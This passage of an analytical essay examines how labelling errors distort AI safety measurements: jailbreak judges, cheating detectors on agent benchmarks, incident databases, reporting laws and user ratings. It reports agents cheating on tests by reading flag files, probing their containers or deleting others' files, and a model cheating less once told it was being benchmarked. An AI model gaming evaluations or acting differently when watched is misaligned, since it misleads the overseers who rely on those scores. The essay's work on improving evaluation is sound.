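A model's description of its own work can also mislead the person who checks the judge. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes runs in which an automated grader accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. After skimming these runs, peralice suspected bugs in the grader, but a closer look showed that the model had reported slightly different numbers from those in its code. A hurried reviewer would have recorded these correct labels as false positives. If some models describe their work more misleadingly than others, the reference labels themselves can have differential errors.

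Differential error can arise even when the judge treats each type of reply the same way for every model. Suppose it wrongly flags 20% of harmless replies about medication and 1% of other harmless replies. If 30% of one model's harmless replies are about medication, the judge's false positive rate for that model is 6.7%. For a more cautious model that discusses medication in only 5% of its harmless replies, the rate is about 2%.

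Testing the judge once on a mixture of models will not show any of this. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers report a judge's performance separately for each model and attack method, and note that studies of attacks on models rarely do so.

### Judges under attack conditions

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the largest attempt among these works to measure such differences. It took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set, and collected replies from four open-weight models using five methods, including simply asking. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. It tested four automated judges on 2,746 of these replies, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and method.

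On a balanced set like this, tossing a coin gives an accuracy of 50%, and J is twice the accuracy minus one. The judges' average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, and it varied with the model being judged. On replies to plain requests, the judge that comes with HarmBench was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B (J = −0.10) and 58% accurate for Gemma 3 27B (J = 0.16). On the Llama replies, a real reduction in harm would have appeared as a slight increase in measured harm.

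Changing the threshold at which a judge flags a reply did not solve the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge, another of the four, scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack method, where 50% is chance.

These results are worse than the judges would achieve on a typical set of outputs, because StrongREJECT, the automated judge that screened replies before people labelled them, had filtered out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. For example, if a second judge wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 harmless replies, its specificity is 95%. But if StrongREJECT wrongly flags 600 of the same replies, including 400 of those 500, the second judge's specificity on those 600 is only 33%. The audit shows that judges do badly on replies that were harmful or that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, but not that they perform at chance on outputs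 in general.

For comparing attacks, though, the flagged replies matter most, because published success rates count them. The paper reports that 1,437 of the replies StrongREJECT flagged were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, but it prints the percentages the other way round, as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports fewer replies at each step up the scale of harm. If so, StrongREJECT's precision on this collection was about 22%.

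The researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision. In the comparison they highlight, Best-of-N had the highest apparent success rate but fell to last place after this adjustment. Best-of-N collects up to 10,000 replies to each request, so false alarms accumulate, as in any test with repeated attempts. Standard evaluations stop at the first flagged reply and count it as a success, so a method can score higher because of the judge's mistakes.

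The new order may still be wrong. For a simple rate over individual replies, the apparent rate times the precision equals Se × θ, the share of replies that are harmful and that the judge catches, so it still leaves out harmful replies that the judge misses. If the judge misses more of them for some methods than for others, the order could change again, and the study's labels are not enough to check this. The adjustment does show that differences in false alarms were large enough to move a method from first to last.

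The researchers suggest counting a request as a success only after collecting several flagged replies to it. With a precision of 22% and independent mistakes, five flagged replies would include at least one harmful reply about 71% of the time. They also propose keeping only the kinds of request that judges handle well. Keeping the best 41 kinds raised average accuracy to 70%, for a J of about 0.4. This makes comparisons cleaner but narrows what they measure, since the researchers suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence. A test without the hard cases could miss a model that handles them unusually badly.

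### Changes in detectors and definitions

Changing the judge between two periods introduces a differential error into the trend. Suppose a model's true failure rate stays at 2%, but its developer replaces the example judge with one that has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The apparent rate falls from 6.5% to about 2.8%. A reader who sees only the published figures would conclude that the developer had cut failures by more than half.

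A better detector can make a company's product seem to be getting worse if the main improvement is that it finds more failures. If the true failure rate stays at 2% and the sensitivity of a judge with no false alarms rises from 50% to 90%, the apparent rate rises from 1% to 1.8%. To separate a change in the judge from a change in the model, the developer can run the new judge on stored outputs from the earlier period. Keeping the old judge is a weaker solution, because its error rates may change as the models it labels start to write differently.

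Definitions can change the result even more. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three estimates of cheating on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. An analysis by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of logs. The Meerkat study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful runs by 22 newer models. Read in order, these figures appear to show a sharp rise in cheating.

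Part of the increase comes from the different denominators. The models in the 2026 audit passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, so cheating accounted for about 15.4% of all attempts, which is still about fifty times the NIST figure. The definitions of cheating also differ. NIST counted cases in which an agent solved an exercise by finding flags or walkthroughs online, and identified three for GPT-5 and one for o3. Kouremetis also counted agents that read flag files from the testing infrastructure or probed the software containers they ran in. The models and auditing methods changed too. The three percentages don't show how much of the remaining difference comes from behaviour. Finding out would require re-auditing the older logs under the newer definition.

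Cheating can also move from a type that a detector finds to one that it misses. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and warned them of the consequences, they cheated less often, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the infrastructure. A detector that looked only for web searches would have exaggerated the improvement.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, used a language model to detect attempts to break the rules of cybersecurity tests. AISI revised this detector several times to reduce false positives, and estimated how much it missed by running it on cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the detector may miss cases. That is correct only if the detector's false positives do not outnumber the cases it misses, and the post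 does not give either error rate. If the true cheating rate were 10% and the detector missed 20% of cases, a false positive rate above 2.2% would make the published figure too high.

*最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026), gives the rates for individual models. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). The apparent improvement and relapse may not be real. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differ by only 13 runs, which is within sampling error, and the detector could produce the same gap by wrongly flagging three more honest runs in every hundred for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.5. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%. The gap between it and GPT-5.4 is probably too large to be chance, but a difference of about seven percentage points in false positive rates would explain it.

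### How much error Gray Swan's cheating rates could survive

The cheating rates that Gray Swan published in December 2026 cover a much wider range. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan tested each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated every variant of a scenario five times.

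Astra has the lowest apparent rate, about 0.8%. The apparent rate can't be lower than the grader's false positive rate, so the grader wrongly flagged at most about 0.8% of Astra's honest runs, apart from sampling error. If its false positive rate were the same for every model, false alarms would add at most 0.8 points to any model's score. If its sensitivity were also the same for every model, the ranking would be right. Labelling errors can therefore explain the gaps only if the grader's error rates differ between models.

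The table shows how much the grader's errors would have to differ between the two models for their true cheating rates to be equal. The third column assumes that the grader's only mistakes are false alarms about the model with the higher score. The last column assumes that its only mistakes are missed cheating by the model with the lower score.

| Models compared | Apparent rates | False positive rate needed | Sensitivity needed |
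|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8%, 4.1% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1%, 8.0% | 4.1% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8.0%, 18.6% | 11.5% | 43% |
| Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.9%, 62.8% | 24% | 81% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8%, 62.8% | 62.5% | 1.3% |

No plausible labelling error could close the gap between the best and worst models. The grader would have to wrongly flag cheating in five out of eight of Gemini 3.8 Flash's honest runs, or miss nearly all of Astra's cheating. Labelling errors could much more easily erase the smaller gaps. The 12-point difference in false alarm rates between the two types of office assistant came from a different judge and task, but a difference of that size would erase any of the first three gaps. Missed cases matter more at the bottom of the ranking, where there is so much cheating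 to miss. If the grader missed just a fifth of Grok 4.7's cheating, Grok would look better than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Sampling error already makes the smallest gaps between models uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers almost the whole range between Astra's score and Gemini 4 Neon's.

The overview page of Gray Swan's tracker gives scores but not the grader's error rates. Evidence from similar tests is mixed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked three ways of detecting cheating on programming problems against human review, and found a language-model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. An OpenTools news item, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of cheating but produced around 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real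 catches. That is a precision of 40%, but calculating the false positive rate would also require the number of honest runs the auditors read.

A grader is most likely to treat models differently in ambiguous cases. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary that the agent should not cross, but someone else might call the deletion careless. If one model tends to make this kind of mistake while another tampers with the scoring program, a stricter definition would lower the first model's score without changing the second's.

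The choice of scenarios also affects comparisons. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, but on an unfinished benchmark that peralice describes, Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. When peralice added a line to one scenario's instructions telling Fable 5.2 that it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work. If they hold up, a model that recognises tests can get a score that is accurate for the test but too low for ordinary use, and perfect grading would not correct it.

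## Misfiled incidents and the ranking of risks

Governments and companies compare kinds of failure as well as models. To decide which to tackle first, they want to know, for example, whether deepfakes do more damage than chatbots that encourage self-harm. Much of their evidence comes from incident databases, which collect reports of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. When an editor files an incident under the wrong risk, one count falls and another rises, so the mistake changes the gap between them by two.

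### How an event becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on contributors who send in news articles, legal filings and social media posts. Human editors accept an event if it involves an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named people sent in 4,932. Most of these people submit whatever they happen to read, so their reading habits shape what the database contains.

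The OECD runs a largely automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news platform supplies groups of related articles, and language models sort each group into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated news. When AIID held 1,460 incidents, the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Duplicates explain some of the difference. The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it can count a report of a lawsuit over a death as a new incident if the report appears months after the first reports of the death. A human editor can add the later article to the existing entry.

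Human editors still have to decide how much to put in one entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. The database has one entry for the scandal, although each family could count as a separate incident. Counting entries therefore understates risks that harm many people through one system relative to risks that harm people one at a time.

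The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds labels to AIID's incidents and so inherits the editors' decisions. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how it works. A language model summarises the reports on each incident, lists the harms and chooses the risk categories. The model then scores the severity of each kind of harm in a second request, which leaves out the original articles' commentary because Mylius found that the commentary contributed to misclassifications.

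### Causes and harms

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides the main incident taxonomies into those that sort incidents by cause and those that sort them by harm. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers the technical causes of a failure, and MIT's causal taxonomy covers who or what was responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and when it occurred. The harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) covers the type of damage, such as physical injury or financial loss. Sidhu and colleagues also count MIT's domain taxonomy as harm-based, but Mylius describes it as a list of types of risk. Mylius added a separate severity scale because the domain taxonomy had no categories for physical harm or financial loss.

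The right category for an incident can depend on the question being asked. If a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer cites it, the cause is a hallucination and the harm is legal liability. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts AI failures into six classes, including one for hallucinations and one for legal liability. Its two annotators both filed such cases under legal liability. Someone counting hallucinations from these labels would therefore miss them, even though the annotators agreed.

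CSET's annotators did not always agree about harm. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but didn't eliminate it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experiences to the task. They don't say how much variation remained. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely coders agreed when using a taxonomy of AI security incidents. Three coders tagged five incidents, and the average overlap between their tags was 0.71, where 1 means identical tags. They disagreed most about harm. ChatGPT's overlap with the human coders was about 0.55.

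Mylius's spot checks of the MIT tracker in April 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had severity scores one or two points away from a human's. Some differed by much more. Errors were more common in categories that depend on the wording of the reports than in those based on quantities. Mylius planned a further validation study and advised readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative until then. Language models have improved a lot since 2025, so the current error rate may be lower, but a better model still cannot supply facts missing from a short news report.

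*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) tested a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, on AIAAIC, another public database of AI incidents and controversies. The study examined what companies and others had done to repair the harm in 1,060 incidents. On a sample of 200, the model identified the actions with 87% accuracy and the people or organisations involved with 79% accuracy.

Labellers can agree more often when a taxonomy is narrow. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, sorted 156 serious failures of Microsoft's AI services into four root causes. When they had 31 of the incidents labelled a second time, Cohen's kappa was 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00). The engineers had internal logs and a rulebook, which editors of news reports lack. If an incident had several causes, they chose the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary. This rule makes it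 easier for two people to agree, but they will agree on the wrong cause if the summary mentions it first.

*Evaluation Blindness* reports perfect agreement between two annotators (a kappa of 1.00), but on only 20 incidents. Annotators who disagree on 14% of incidents would still have about a one in twenty chance of agreeing on all 20. The second annotator also had a disclosed connection to the research.

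These figures show how often labels differ, but a ranking depends on where the misfiled incidents go.

### How misfiling reverses a ranking

Suppose 90 incidents truly belong to risk A and 100 to risk B. Editors file a quarter of the B incidents as A, and 5% of the A incidents as B. On average, the database will look like this:

| | Truly A | Truly B | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filed as A** | 85.5 | 25 | 110.5 |
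| **Filed as B** | 4.5 | 75 | 79.5 |
| **True total** | 90 | 100 | 190 |

B is 11% more common than A, but A appears 39% more common than B in the record. With ten times as many incidents, the record would still contain more entries for A than for B, 1,105 to 795.

Multiplying this database's confusion matrix by the true counts gives the recorded ones:

$$\begin{pmatrix}110.5\\79.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.25\\0.05&0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}90\\100\end{pmatrix}$$

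An analyst who knows the matrix can run the calculation backwards. The recorded total is 190, so if B is the true number of B incidents, A is 190 − B. The incidents filed as B consist of 5% of the A incidents and 75% of the B incidents:

$$0.05(190-B)+0.75B=79.5$$

This simplifies to 9.5 + 0.70B = 79.5, so B is 100 and A is 90. With more categories, the analyst multiplies the recorded counts by the inverse of the matrix, which solves all the equations at once.

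The ranking is sensitive to the misfiling rates. If editors had filed 15% of B incidents as A instead of 25%, the same record would imply 102.5 A incidents and 87.5 B incidents, making A more common. The two risks would be equally common at a misfiling rate of about 21%. If an analyst re-read 100 true B incidents and found 25 misfiled, the 95% interval for the rate would run from about 17% to 34%. That range includes 21%, so the sample would be too small to settle which risk is more common.

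With only two categories, equal misfiling rates below 50% shrink the gap between the counts but preserve their order. With three, the order can change even when the rates are equal. Suppose the true counts are 90 for A, 100 for B and 200 for C, and editors misfile a tenth of each. If C's misfiled incidents all go to A, while those from A and B go to C, the record will show 101 for A, 90 for B and 199 for C. A overtakes B because it receives the misfiled incidents from the largest category.

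A shortcut corrects one category at a time:

$$\text{true count}=\text{recorded count}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Multiplying a count by precision leaves only the correctly filed incidents. Dividing by recall adds back those that editors filed elsewhere. For A, precision is 85.5/110.5, or 77%, and recall is 95%, so the estimate falls from 110.5 to 90. For B, precision is 94% and recall is 75%, so the estimate rises from 79.5 to 100. The correction lowers a count when precision is below recall and raises it when precision is above recall.

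### The OWASP analysis

The security organisation OWASP publishes a Top 10 of the most important risks for software built on language models. The list has traditionally relied on a vote by practitioners. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the practitioners' ranking with one based on incidents. Lambros and Wilson are both leaders of the project, but their analysis is not an official OWASP publication.

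Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 incidents. Of the 6,639 that received a usable label, 6,297 came from three databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC. Three language models classified each incident as one of 20 risks or "out of scope". Lambros and Wilson estimated the precision of the labels from 323 hand-checked classifications and a set of 1,200 incidents that one reviewer labelled.

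Precision was 93% for prompt injection, an attack that places malicious instructions in text the model reads. It was 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which AI systems use to look up related material. About seven in eight incidents with that label belonged elsewhere, often under data poisoning. Precision was 31% for the exposure of hidden instructions, which the models confused with prompt injection because attackers often do both. One category's estimate of 33% was based on a single observation, with an interval from 3% to 78%.

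Some incidents fit several categories. A deepfake video that spreads political lies is misinformation, a deliberate abuse of AI, and possibly an attack that uses video to get past a safety filter. OWASP's candidate list had a separate entry for each, so the entries' counts depended partly on which one the classifier assigned. Careful reviewers may also disagree about such cases, and then a confusion matrix can't be used to determine the true count.

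Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts with a measurement-error model, which treats each recorded count as a noisy measurement of an unknown true rate. The model combines the count with the estimated precision and recall, and carries the uncertainty in all three through to the ranking. It produced 16,000 plausible sets of true rates. Ranking the risks in each set shows how much a risk's rank can change while remaining consistent with the data.

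Most could move a long way. The disclosure of sensitive information ranked somewhere between first and sixth, but the 90% intervals for most risks covered ten or more of the 20 places. The experts and the incident data disagreed most about these five:

| Risk | Expert rank | Incident rank (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4–18) |
| Planting false information in an agent's memory | 4 | 16 (6–20) |
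| Attacks through connections to outside tools | 7 | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) |
| Deliberate abuse of language models | 17 | 8 (3–15) |

Overall, the weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. Labelling errors are only one possible reason for the weak agreement. The experts voted on importance, while the incident data measure frequency, and a rare risk can be important. Lambros and Wilson also suggest that defences stop many prompt injections, and that the public record does not yet reflect newer threats such as memory poisoning.

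The paper is inconsistent about the direction of its correction. It says in one passage that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise, but in another that these categories appear to have more incidents than they do, which is a reason to lower the count. If 100 incidents have a label with 13% precision, only 13 of them are labeled correctly. The corrected count will exceed 100 only if recall is below 13%, and the increase then comes from incidents the label missed.

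The model does assume recall that low. Lambros and Wilson had no direct measurement of recall for AIAAIC incidents in 16 of the 20 risks, so they assumed an average of about 1%. They had no measurement of precision either, and assumed an average of 50%. In the shortcut formula, these averages multiply a recorded count by about 50, so 20 incidents would become roughly 1,000. The full model uses a wide range of values instead of the averages, but the example shows how much the assumptions can change an estimate. Misinformation ranks second largely because of incidents from AIAAIC, so some of its lead may come from these assumptions.

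The paper is also unclear about how it treats irrelevant incidents. It says the three models placed 2,394 incidents, or 36% of the labelled collection, out of scope. These include facial recognition errors and discriminatory hiring tools, which cause real harm but aren't weaknesses of language models. Later it says the 2026 classifier "never predicts" this category and files every incident under one of the 20 risks, including the roughly 38% of the 1,200 reviewed incidents that belong to none. Both statements could be true only if they describe different classifiers or different stages of the analysis, and the paper doesn't explain whether they do.

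If the classifier never uses a category, its row in the confusion matrix contains only zeros, and the matrix has no inverse. No correction can recover the number of out-of-scope incidents from the recorded counts alone. The shortcut can still remove these incidents from the other categories, because they lower those categories' precision. But this requires measuring precision on a sample with the right share of out-of-scope incidents, and all 323 hand checks came from the software vulnerability databases.

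The reference labels also have a weakness. The reviewer first labelled each incident without seeing the models' votes, and disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer made a final decision and overruled the models on 553 of the 1,200 incidents, or 46%. The reviewer must therefore have switched to the models' answer on roughly 350 incidents or more. The votes may have helped the reviewer notice something they had missed, or the reviewer may have deferred to the models, in which case the precision figures are too high. Labels from a second reviewer who never saw the votes could help distinguish between these explanations.

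Lambros and Wilson conclude that the ranking is robust because four "frontier" models failed to improve on it. Three of the four appear to be the same models that labelled the incidents, and all four date from 2024 or 2025. The test is therefore weak evidence of what a current model would find. Misfiled incidents have a limited effect on the OWASP list because the blended ranking gives the incident data a weight of only one quarter.

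### Stories that count as thousands of cases

A single database entry can describe one death or a whole class of harms. Mengesha and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to count the conversations in which US users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. They had a language model search AIID for matching incidents and estimate how many cases each one described.

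For 2024, the model found two incidents, each about one person's suicide, for a harm count of two. For 2025, it found 12 incidents with a harm count of between 10,014 and 110,025. Six were about individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite stories that combined many cases or described a general problem. Two of the composite stories account for nearly all the increase. One was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other assessed chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide. OpenAI's estimate is based on what users wrote and does not count harmful replies.

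The error rate per entry is a poor guide to the accuracy of such a total. A search could get 11 of the 12 entries right and still produce a total that is off by tens of thousands of cases if the twelfth was a composite story.

The researchers found eight matches in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, one case remained for 2024, with a harm count of one, and three for 2025, with a harm count of four. Measured harm therefore grew fourfold by the cleaned OECD counts, almost tenfold by the raw OECD matches, and at least five-thousandfold by the AIID harm count, so chatbots and self-harm could appear almost anywhere in a ranking of the fastest-growing risks.

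Mengesha and colleagues estimated the trend from usage data and test results instead of these counts. They applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent to estimates of US chatbot use, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Using OpenAI's test results, they then estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By this estimate, the number of conversations with a bad response rose by two thirds, while their share of all relevant conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

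The fall in the share is more credible than the totals. The researchers used the same 0.15% for both years, so an error in it cancels out when they divide bad responses by conversations. OpenAI measured the rates of bad responses on deliberately challenging conversations, but the researchers applied them to every conversation about suicide or self-harm, so the true number of bad responses is probably well below 4 million.

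### Incidents that never reach a database

Even if every label in a database were corrected, the database would still lack the events that nobody reported. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an event must pass to be included. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and keep a record, and the record has to reach a person who will report it. The report then has to reach the database and fall within its scope. If each of these six filters let through half of the events that reached it, fewer than 2% of all events would be included.

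Some kinds of incident are much more likely to reach a database than others. A shocking reply from an American chatbot can go viral and enter several databases within days, while a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear in any. These differences can distort the gap between two risks, or reverse their ranking, even if the editors make no mistakes. Suppose a database correctly records 90 incidents of risk A and 100 of risk B. If people report half of all A incidents but only a tenth of B incidents, the true numbers are 180 and 1,000, so B is more than five times as common as A. When a database has both misfiled and unreported incidents, the analyst should undo the misfiling first and then divide by the share reported, because editors can only misfile the incidents that reach them.

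Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to see how many incidents are missing from AIID. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these mandatory reports with AIID's incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID recorded at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions.

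The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, and shifting one of them by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation either. Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month of each series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.062. The paper bases this on 85 months, but the period it names has only 74, so the exact figures need checking.

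Mislabelling cannot explain much of this gap, because a collision involving a self-driving car is easy to recognise. Most of the missing collisions probably never appeared in the news. Some of the mismatch comes from scope, since AIID included incidents involving cars outside California and Teslas under human supervision, which the state's testing reports don't cover. Abraham and colleagues removed these incidents only later in their analysis.

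California's mileage data also let researchers separate risk from exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm. A fleet that drives twice as far will have twice as many crashes if it is equally safe. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of AIID incidents stayed roughly flat while the number per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to growing deployment rather than worsening safety. However, the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data don't show that the cars became safer.

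Most AI risks have no measure of use comparable to the miles driven by self-driving cars. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of times people had starred eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting for stars and media attention, they found that the risk jumped in March 2022, whereas the raw number of incidents surged only in 2023. Such an adjustment may help to date a change within one risk, but it cannot show whether deepfakes are riskier than self-driving cars, because incidents per star and incidents per mile have no common unit.

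Other industries have much better coverage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports come from one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7%. Overlapping sources also help analysts find events that one source missed, which is harder when every AI database draws on the same news stories.

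### When the law sets the threshold

New reporting laws will capture incidents that journalists never hear about, but companies will have to decide which events meet the legal definition. The EU AI Act covers "serious incidents", which, according to Sidhu and colleagues, include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other cases. Filing an incident under the wrong type of harm can therefore change the deadline, and deciding that the harm was not "serious" removes the duty to report it.

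California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Even if no one is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The usual deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

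The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses California's definition. An earlier version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A case in which a model deceived its developer without hurting anyone would count under the final version but would not have met the earlier threshold.

Even specialists can differ on the wording of SB 53. Sidhu and colleagues quote it as covering the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if the theft results in "death or bodily injury". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) adds property damage to that list. If a thief used a stolen model to wreck a factory's machines without injuring anyone, the law would cover the theft only under the second reading.

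Gomez and colleagues examined how such rules work in practice by designing eight criteria and applying them to ten incidents. The criteria include whether AI caused the harm, how severe it was, and whether it crossed borders. Five incidents qualified for international escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for no action. One of these last three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

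Some results depended on whether related incidents were grouped. In one case, thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score two or three on their five-point severity scale, below the escalation threshold of four. The case qualified only after they grouped the images by common cause. They say that SB 53 and the EU AI Act lack a working rule for such grouping, whereas EU rules for financial firms require it.

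The severity scores were less clear-cut. The paper says the grouped images passed the severity threshold, but also that they scored only three in each separate category of harm when measured against the scale's numerical descriptions. The decision to escalate therefore depended on which reading the researchers used. Small scoring errors matter most near a threshold. If 900 incidents should score three and 100 should score four, and a judge puts a tenth of each group on the wrong side of the threshold, 180 incidents will qualify instead of 100.

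The test shows where classification becomes difficult, but it can't measure how many serious incidents the laws would miss. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the results themselves, without an independent reference label for which incidents deserved escalation. Regulators will face a similar problem, because they will receive the events that companies labelled as reportable and can't tell from those reports alone how many others the companies wrongly left out.

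Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues give psychological harm from chatbots as an example and cite about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation". That number is based on an OpenAI figure of 0.07%, which covers only possible psychosis or mania. OpenAI separately estimates 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent, so the combined group could be about three times as large, depending on the overlap.

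Gomez and colleagues propose continuously monitoring the rate of harms like these and requiring a report when it rises abnormally above a baseline. Banks do something similar with fraud losses. The proposal would catch gradual changes that no single incident reveals, but changing the detector could set off a false alarm or hide a real increase.

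## User ratings and complaints as failure labels

Many companies already continuously monitor how often users complain. A thumbs-down, a written complaint or a lost comparison between two replies is a failure label with its own sensitivity and specificity. Most users never rate anything, and a complaint rate counts their silence as "no failure".

### Responding and rating

A failed reply gets a thumbs-down only if the user decides to rate it and then rates it badly. Sensitivity is the product of the two probabilities:

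$$Se = P(\text{rates} \mid \text{failure}) \times P(\text{thumbs-down} \mid \text{rates, failure})$$

If users rate 5% of failed replies and 60% of those ratings are negative, sensitivity is 3%. The false positive rate is calculated the same way, so if users rate 2% of good replies and 5% of those ratings are negative, the rate is 0.1%.

The first probability is usually small. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google. A sample of 372 developers sent about 36,000 messages but rated only about 200 replies, or 0.6%. If 5% of the replies were failures, sensitivity was at most about 11%, even if every rating was a justified complaint.

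People rate much more often when asked. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 people who had agreed to give feedback on an AI agent for genetic analysis did so 96 times over 111 conversations.

Those who respond unprompted are often the unhappy ones. Suppose a share q of replies satisfy their users, and dissatisfied users are k times as likely to leave a rating. The share of ratings that are positive is then

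$$\frac{q}{q + k(1-q)}$$

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system with 34% positive feedback and an estimated true quality of 83%. If different response rates explain the whole gap, dissatisfied users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied users. The 83% is the output of a correction method, so it doesn't independently confirm that the method works.

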